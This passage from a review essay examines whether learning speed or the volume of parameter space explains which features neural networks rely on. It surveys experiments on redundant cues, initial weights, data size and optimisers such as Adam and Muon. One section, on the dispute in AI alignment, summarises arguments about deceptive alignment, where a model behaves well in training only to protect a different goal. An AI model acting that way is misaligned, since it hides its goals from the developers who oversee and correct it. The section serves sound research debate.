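Pakman and colleagues estimated the number of networks at each level of accuracy, which physicists call a density of states. This let them use up to 600 training images and all ten digits. Each weight was either +1 or −1, so the base network's 75,958 weights had 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

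Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, takes a random walk through these settings. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights, which would move the network from accuracies (A, Q) to (A′, Q′). It accepts the move with probability

min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′))

using its current estimate of g. It then raises the estimate for wherever the walk now stands. This makes frequently visited accuracies less attractive and pushes the walk towards rare ones. Once the walk visits every combination about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

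Among the settings that fit every training image, most had a test accuracy close to a single peak. Random search would almost always land near this value. For the base network on MNIST, the test accuracies were, in per cent:

| Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient descent on all images at once | Gradient descent in small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
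| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |

The advantage of full gradient descent fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. Across three networks, two datasets and both kinds of gradient descent, the gap was always smaller with 600 images than with 30, but in four of the twelve comparisons it grew between 300 and 600 images.

Percentage points may also exaggerate the trend, because the two methods have less room to differ as they approach 100% accuracy. The random fits in the table made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with small-batch training, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. It is therefore unclear whether volume would explain nearly everything with a large enough dataset.

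Pakman and colleagues wanted to reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with a study that used more data and reached the opposite conclusion. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated volumes with methods from molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving particles. They use "entropy" to mean the logarithm of the volume. In the version published in 2026, they reported that the highest-volume networks generally did better on new data than trained ones, especially when the networks were narrow. This continued earlier work on a toy problem in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, where Zhang (2022) found that typical networks that fitted points on a spiral were very accurate on new points.

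Dataset size may explain the disagreement, but so may the networks and sampling methods, which also differ between the studies. The effect of network size is unsettled too. Peleg and Hein found that random fits did about equally well at every width and worse with more layers. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) that in some simple settings width makes random fits worse and depth makes them better. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, wider networks did slightly better in five of six cases, while deeper ones did better in three and worse in three.

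### The experiment nobody has done

These tests all measure accuracy on new data rather than which of two redundant cues a network uses, so they give only indirect evidence about why a network prefers colour to shape.

Equal test scores don't show that gradient descent and random sampling find the same kind of solution. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared high-volume networks with trained ones after both had learned the general rule for modular arithmetic. When both then memorised new, noisy examples, the high-volume networks still scored about 95% on the original task, compared with about 75% for the trained ones.

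Asking which cue a network uses is also better defined than asking how accurate it is. Pakman and colleagues object that "generalising well" depends on which new data a researcher chooses, so it isn't a property of a solution alone. That problem doesn't arise when we ask whether a network labels a red square by its colour.

A small version of the missing experiment looks feasible. The training set could be eight red circles and eight green squares in varied positions. A researcher would draw random networks until a few thousand fitted all 16 images, train a few thousand more by gradient descent, and show both groups red squares and green circles to see whether they classify by color or shape. Timing how fast networks learn color alone and shape alone would show which cue the speed account predicts. The most informative pairs of cues would be those in which the cue that networks learn faster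 is rarer among the random fits, because the two accounts then predict different choices.

Changing the scale of the initial weights would be a further test. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change the network's classifications. The mix of colour-based and shape-based networks among random fits would therefore stay the same, but training would change, as it did for Peleg and Hein. If a different scale made trained networks switch from colour to shape, the volume of each solution couldn't explain the switch.

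Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing experiment in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*. They paired digits with photographs, as Shah and colleagues had, and a standard ReLU network again used only the digits. They then searched for new activation functions. In each round they trained a fresh network, measured its accuracy on images where only one cue was informative, and adjusted the activation function to raise that accuracy. One resulting function shifted networks towards the photographs and another towards the digits, with no change to the training images.

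Teney and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple cues comes from the architecture and isn't an inevitable effect of gradient descent. In a separate experiment with tabular data, they randomly changed the parameters of trained networks and found that complex functions were more common around the networks with learned activation functions. This fits the volume account. But a new activation function also changes how fast a network learns each cue, and the search selected for whatever worked, so it could have succeeded by changing speed, volume or both.

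The shift towards the photographs also reversed with enough further training, and the networks again relied mainly on the digits. This is a problem for a strict speed account. The volume account could explain it if noise in training slowly moved networks towards the more common solution, although the widening margin might have the same effect.

### When the chosen feature depends on the amount of data

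Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network behaves as if it were compressing its training labels. To send someone the labels of N images, we could first describe a rule p for predicting them and then correct the rule's mistakes. The total cost in bits is

cost = L(p) + N × (average cost per label)

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description. The first part is fixed, while the second grows with the data. A simple but unreliable rule is therefore cheapest for small datasets, and a complex but accurate one for large datasets.

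Suppose that the digits in a set of images predict the labels perfectly and that describing the digit rule takes 800 bits more than describing the colour rule. (The 800 is only an illustration.) The point at which the digit rule becomes cheaper depends on how often colour is right:

| How often colour is right | Cost per label using colour | Images needed before digits are cheaper |
|---|---|---|
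| 75% | 0.81 bits | about 990 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | about 1,700 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | about 9,900 |
| 100% | 0 bits | no number is enough |

The last row describes redundant cues. For these, the theory predicts that a network will use the simpler cue however much data it has. The other two accounts usually predict the same.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits, with labels that depended on whether the digit was 5 or more. In one experiment, colour matched the label 75% of the time and the digit always did. Networks relied on colour when trained on small datasets and on the digit when trained on large ones. In another, the digit matched the label only 85% of the time, but one column of pixels contained one of 100 patterns that showed how to interpret the colour. Networks used the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the patterns when they had enough data.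 Across many versions of both experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually rather than suddenly, as the theory predicts they should.

To estimate L(p), they trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and measured how quickly the error fell as they added examples. A rule counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Wolnitza and Dellen's experiment needed a similar follow-up test, using learning curves for single cues to predict which cue networks choose across many comparisons. The main difference is that these curves measure learning by the number of examples, whereas convergence time is measured in training steps.

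The speed account can explain the switch if we treat memorisation as another competitor. Colour should be faster to learn than the digits at every dataset size, so the speeds of those two cues alone can't explain it. But a network that has learned colour still gets a quarter of the images wrong, and it can correct them by learning the digits or by memorising each exception. With 100 images there are about 25 exceptions, which may be quick to memorise. With 10,000 there are about 2,500, while the rule for digits is no more complex than before. As the dataset grows, learning the digits eventually becomes the faster way to remove the remaining error.

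The volume account has a similar explanation. Each memorised exception makes a function more complex and therefore rarer among random networks, so a colour rule with 2,500 exceptions should be far rarer than one with 25.

Differences in training length may also explain the switch. Marty and colleagues trained in batches of 64 and stopped when the network had gone three epochs without enough improvement. Three epochs are 6 steps with 100 images and 471 steps with 10,000, so networks with little data may have stopped before they had time to learn the digits. Repeating the experiment with the same number of steps at every dataset size would show how much this matters. If the switching points stayed the same, training length couldn't explain them, though a race between memorising and learning digits still could.

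### Why speed and volume are hard to separate

Guess and check draws parameters at random, so the solutions that fill more of parameter space are also found sooner on average, and the two explanations are the same. If colour-based solutions turn up once in 1,000 draws and shape-based ones once in 100,000, the average waiting times are 1,000 and 100,000 draws, and the search would find a colour-based solution first about 99% of the time.

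This connection may partly hold for gradient descent too, even though it isn't random search. Mingard and colleagues compare gradient descent to the "arrival of the frequent" in evolution, where a population tends to reach a structure first if many different genotypes produce it. Because they stopped each training run as soon as the network fitted the data, they suggest that this comparison may describe their networks better than theories in which training explores the whole parameter space. If they are right, volume affects the choice by making some solutions quicker to reach, so learning speed is part of the volume explanation.

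Speed and volume also tend to be correlated, because many parameter settings can compute a simple rule and the gradient towards it is usually strong from the start. Scimeca and colleagues' measurements don't separate the two either, since colour needed the fewest parameters and had the largest basin.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) distinguishes the volume of a region of uniformly low loss from the volume of a basin of attraction. In the squared-parameter model, only the basin changed with learning speed. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out that many small minima of the same kind could add up to a large volume, so measuring the space around one trained network could greatly underestimate how common its solution is.

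### The dispute in AI alignment

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, draw on both accounts when they argue about which goals training will produce. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger considers models that behave well in training only to protect a different goal. He argues that such deception is likely whether path dependence is high, so that the result depends on details such as whether a model acquires its goals before it understands the training process, or low, so that training finds the simplest model that fits by any route. Part of his reason is that a great many goals would lead a deceptive model to behave well during training. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that networks fail on new data,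 since far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed. Defenders of the counting argument answer that one should count parameter settings, or give simpler models more weight, instead of counting functions equally. The experiments with seven yes-or-no inputs support Belrose and Pope's objection to counting functions equally, because choosing evenly among all the functions that fitted the data gave results no better than chance, while real networks did much better on simple targets. The experiments don't settle whether training is likely to produce deceptive models, because nobody has measured how much of parameter space different goals fill.

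## What happens when the order or speed of learning is changed?

In most experiments so far, researchers let networks learn the cues in their usual order and then checked which one the networks used. A few researchers have reversed the order, begun training from an unusual starting point, or changed how fast a network learns each feature. Their results show fairly clearly that the course of training can affect the final network. The results are less informative about which cue a network uses, because most of these researchers measured accuracy or what the inner layers represent.

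### Teaching the hard feature first

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained four-layer networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The networks learned to output both with perfect accuracy on new lists. The easy feature explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer's activity than the hard one did, and the amount it explained kept growing long after the networks had learned it.

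In another experiment, the researchers added the easy feature only after the networks had learned the hard one. This narrowed the gap between how much of the networks' activity each feature explained, but the easy feature still explained more. Learning order therefore accounts for some, but not all, of the easy feature's dominance.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the measure, which leaves out the various intermediate steps a network can use to compute an odd-or-even sum. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted all the variation explained by any of the 16 patterns of the four entries. With this wider count, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and the hard feature sometimes scored slightly higher. A large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together. However, the wider count favors the hard feature because it includes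 any trace of the four entries, even one that plays no part in computing the sum.

This experiment doesn't test which of two redundant cues a network will use, because each feature had its own output and the networks had to learn both. Shah and colleagues' experiment, in which networks learned slabs before a linear feature that predicted the same label, comes closer to testing this.

The order in which a network learns features doesn't reliably predict even how strongly it represents them. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report colour, texture and shape. Shape was the slowest feature to learn for both ordinary convolutional networks and ResNets, which have connections that let information skip layers. Yet the ordinary networks represented colour most strongly, while the ResNets represented shape most strongly.

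### Starting from a bad solution

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, changed the starting point more drastically. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some of the pixels and gave every copy a random label. After a network had memorised these labels, they trained it on the original images with the correct ones. These are the test accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

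| Method in the final stage | Random initial weights | Weights from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With altered copies of the images | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

All these networks fitted essentially every training image. With plain gradient descent, the bad start lowered accuracy on new images by almost 29 percentage points. From that start, the weights also moved only about 0.2 times their final size, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. The network apparently changed its weights just enough to fit the correct labels.

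The starting point affected the result, as we would expect if training stops at an adequate solution near where it began. That effect is harder to reconcile with a strong volume account. The network, images and loss in the final stage were the same for both starts, so the volume of each kind of solution was the same too. If gradient descent sampled evenly from the settings that fit the images, the start wouldn't matter.

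However, momentum alone was enough to remove the effect of the bad start. Momentum adds part of the previous steps to each new one. At the setting Liu and colleagues used, it makes repeated steps in the same direction up to ten times as large, so it may have worked mainly by making the steps bigger.

With all three additions, the network's weights moved a distance 12.4 times the size of the final weights, which Liu and colleagues interpret as an escape from the bad region. Most of that distance could just be shrinkage caused by weight decay, since the starting weights must have been roughly 11 to 13 times as large as the final ones.

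### How long the initial weights matter

Initial weights can hurt test accuracy even when no random labels are involved. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 after multiplying its usual initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale. Their average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest.

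More training didn't help, and in a separate set of single runs, the spread was still about 26 points after 5,000 epochs. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, reduced it to 4.3 points in the usual 300 epochs. Gradient descent with a standard tuned recipe (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered images) reduced it to zero and raised test accuracy to 94.2%.

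The two-layer linear network from earlier, with output abx, shows how plain gradient descent can preserve a trace of its initial weights. Let g be the pull on the product ab. One step adds ηbg to a and ηag to b, so the difference between their squares becomes

(a² − b²)(1 − η²g²)

This difference never changes with infinitely small steps, and with finite steps it shrinks only in proportion to the square of the learning rate. Weight decay shrinks it much more directly, by making both weights smaller at every step.

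Das and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the progress of plain gradient descent by the sum of η² over all steps, divided by the batch size. Calculating this for their runs, and ignoring the gradual reduction of the learning rate in the 300-epoch runs, gives:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Sum of η² ÷ batch size | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
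| 0.001 | 128 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

The measure predicts the spread much better than the number of epochs. By this measure, a network with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 would need about three million epochs to match the last row. A network that keeps its first cue for thousands of epochs at a low learning rate might therefore drop it quickly at an ordinary rate.

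Neither Liu and colleagues nor Das and colleagues tested which features their networks used, so both results concern only accuracy. Large initial weights change how a network learns from the first step onward, as the calculations for linear networks showed. Some of the spread may come from this rather than from the network missing a good solution it could have reached.

### Penalising confident answers

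Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs described earlier, is meant to keep a leading feature from hindering the learning of others. In the coloured-digit experiment from *Gradient Starvation*, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% reached by a network trained on grey images.

Networks trained with the penalty still learned colour. On blank coloured images, they scored 9.4%, the same as networks trained without it, because both followed the misleading colour. When the images also contained a digit, the network trained with the penalty mostly followed the digit, so the penalty changed which of the two features determined the answer.

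The method also worked on photographs of celebrities, in which few of the blond people were men. The network had to identify hair colour. Its accuracy on the group it did worst on rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while its average accuracy fell by about three points. This also suggests that the network used gender less, since relying on it causes errors mainly in the rare groups.

But these results are weak evidence about learning speed. On the coloured digits, where colour was the better predictor in training, the penalty lowered training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%, so it did more than change which of two equally accurate solutions the network learned. The researchers also tuned the method on the test images with misleading colours, as was usual for this dataset.

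The two-weight model suggests that the penalty wouldn't help at all with some redundant cues. In that model, both features contribute to a single output that has the same size for every example. Once the output is large enough for the penalty to balance the cross-entropy, both weights stop changing. In the squared-parameter version with tiny, equal initial weights, feature 1 would still supply nearly all of the prediction.

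The spectral decoupling penalty should help more when the leading feature separates some examples less clearly than others. It favours outputs of similar size, and the network may need another feature to even them out. That is probably why the penalty produced a curved boundary between the two crescents, where the horizontal coordinate alone leaves some points close to the boundary. If so, spectral decoupling works at least partly by changing which solutions have a low loss, and its success doesn't show that learning speed caused the network's original preference.

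### Slowing the feature in the lead

Sharpness-aware minimisation was designed to find flat minima, but it also changes how quickly features are learned relative to each other. At each step it first moves the parameters a short way in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original parameters. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) compared it with ordinary gradient descent on four image datasets. The researchers fitted a linear decoder to each trained network's last layer, using images in which each dataset's two features were unrelated.

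The decoder identified the harder feature more accurately after sharpness-aware training in all four cases. For the celebrity photographs, its error on gender, the harder feature, fell from 20.9% to 15.1%. The other three improvements were smaller, between about 1 and 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy on the easier feature usually improved too. Springer and colleagues didn't test which feature the original networks relied on when the two conflicted, so these results concern what the networks represented.

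These results count somewhat against the flatness view, which holds that networks prefer easy cues because training searches for flat minima. Scimeca and colleagues found flatter loss around networks that used colour, the easiest cue in their study. If the view were right, a stronger search for flat minima might be expected to weaken the harder feature, but the networks represented it better.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues built a toy problem with two redundant features. The label could be determined from either a point's position along a line or which of two interlocking spirals it was on. The network processed the line and the spiral separately, multiplied each result by a final weight, and added them. In this version, only the final weights were moved in the direction that increased the loss before the network's gradient was calculated.

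The uphill move reduces the line's final weight relative to the spiral's. This has two effects on the gradient:

- The size of the update to each feature's inner layers depends on its final weight, so the network takes larger steps towards the spiral and smaller ones towards the line.
- Examples that the line already classifies confidently regain some influence, especially if the network reads their spiral badly.

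Springer and colleagues then imposed each effect separately during training. Each improved the network's representation of the spiral by a similar amount, and together they matched the improvement from the uphill move.

Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to changing only a feature's learning speed. It is good evidence that the usual difference in speed causes a network to represent the slower feature poorly, at least in this toy problem. It is less clear that the network *used* the spiral more, because the ratio between the two final weights hardly depended on how far uphill the parameters moved, and Springer and colleagues report no test on points where the line and spiral gave different labels.

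### Does an optimiser change more than speed?

Changing the optimiser doesn't change the training data or the loss, so each solution still fills the same volume of parameter space. If the network then relies on a different cue, volume alone can't explain the change.

Adam divides the running average of each parameter's gradient by a measure of its recent size. In the simplest version, called sign descent, every parameter moves by the same amount and only the direction depends on the gradient. Applying this rule to the squared-parameter model gives a very different result from gradient descent:

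| Initial w₁ | Initial w₂ | Share from feature 1, gradient descent | Share from feature 1, sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 99.5% | 67% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 61% | 62% |

Sign descent changes both parameters by the same amount, so the stronger feature contributes more only because each unit of its weight has twice the effect. Feature 2's head start also matters much less, because it is a small fixed amount that training doesn't multiply. This fits Das and colleagues' finding that networks trained with Adam depended less on their initial weights.

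In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks to separate images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. The 0s had a small red patch in the corner and the other digits had a green one, so either the digit or the patch was enough to give the right answer. The test images had the patch colours swapped, so each answer could match only one of the two cues. A network trained with gradient descent gave the digit's label 66.6% of the time, compared with 86% for one trained with Adam. Adam therefore cut the share of answers that followed the patch from about a third to 14%.

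On a harder task, switching from gradient descent to Adam mostly changed the networks' representations. Vasudeva and colleagues again paired digits with photographs, with the digit agreeing with the label 95% of the time and the photograph always agreeing. In the worst group of images where the two conflicted, networks gave the photograph's label 0.8% of the time when trained with gradient descent and 14.2% when trained with Adam, so they still followed the digit in most cases. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised these scores to 71.0% and 84.7%, respectively.

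Adam doesn't always favour harder features. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments on lists of zeros and ones, all the optimisers produced a similar bias towards representing the easy feature. Adam produced a slight bias towards the hard one only late in training, and only when the researchers also used moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Results for Muon, a newer optimiser, make it harder to defend the simple view that learning speed explains which features a network learns. Before each step, Muon splits each layer's gradient into directions of different strengths and makes those strengths equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared Muon with gradient descent on images of handwritten digits, each with one extra bright pixel. The pixel's position always indicated the digit, so a network could identify the digit from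 either the pixel or the handwriting.

When Dragutinović and colleagues moved the pixel to the position for a different digit, the network trained with gradient descent more often predicted the digit shown, while the one trained with Muon more often predicted the digit matching the pixel. Making the pixel brighter reversed which optimiser did better on images with only a digit. They explain that gradient descent concentrates on whichever feature is stronger, while Muon learns both at similar speeds. On their account, the digit is the stronger feature when the pixel is faint, so gradient descent's focus on the stronger feature helps.

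Reading the pixel is a much simpler rule than recognising a digit, yet networks trained with gradient descent didn't always rely on it, so a feature's strength seems to matter separately from the simplicity of the rule. The volume account might explain part of this, since one faint pixel has little influence on the output of a random network. But it can't explain why two optimisers produced networks that relied on different features of the same images.

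Equal speeds can also lead to worse solutions. In a version of the routing task from *The Neural Race Reduction*, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network on 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output channels. Gradient descent found the shared solution and handled the other 35 correctly. A simplified form of Muon reached a different solution, which fitted the trained combinations perfectly but failed on the other 35.

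Muon's behaviour also depends on batch size. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that noise from small batches can make Muon learn the strongest features first. In vision and language models, smaller batches also led to representations that used fewer independent directions. So Muon may learn features equally only in some training setups.

These comparisons show that the choice of optimiser affects the final solution as well as the time it takes to get there, but they don't show that the change in speed is the reason. Optimisers can also differ in which solution they approach over long training. For a linear classifier, gradient descent approaches the widest-margin solution described earlier, while Adam approaches the solution with the widest margin for a given *largest* weight. In the two-weight linear model, these solutions have the same 80–20 and 67–33 splits that gradient descent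 and sign descent reach when they start from zero. We therefore can't tell from the final weights alone whether the result came from the different learning speeds or from the different solutions the optimisers approach in the long run.

Vasudeva and colleagues' theorems suggest that an optimizer's long-run tendency toward certain solutions does affect which features a network learns. They use a loss that keeps rewarding larger outputs at a constant rate, so the gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes confident, and learning a fast feature can't leave too little gradient to learn a slow one. Gradient descent still converges to a rule that uses one feature, while sign descent converges to one that uses both. In that setting, the difference doesn't depend on training stopping at the first adequate solution.

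Switching optimisers partway through training would help separate the two explanations. A researcher could train a network with gradient descent until it relied on the coloured patch, then continue with Adam on the same images. If the network kept using the patch, Adam's effect would seem to depend on what the network learns early. If it switched to the digit, Adam would also have a bias that can change which feature a trained network relies on. Switching from Adam to gradient descent would show whether a network that had learned to use the digit changed to using the patch.
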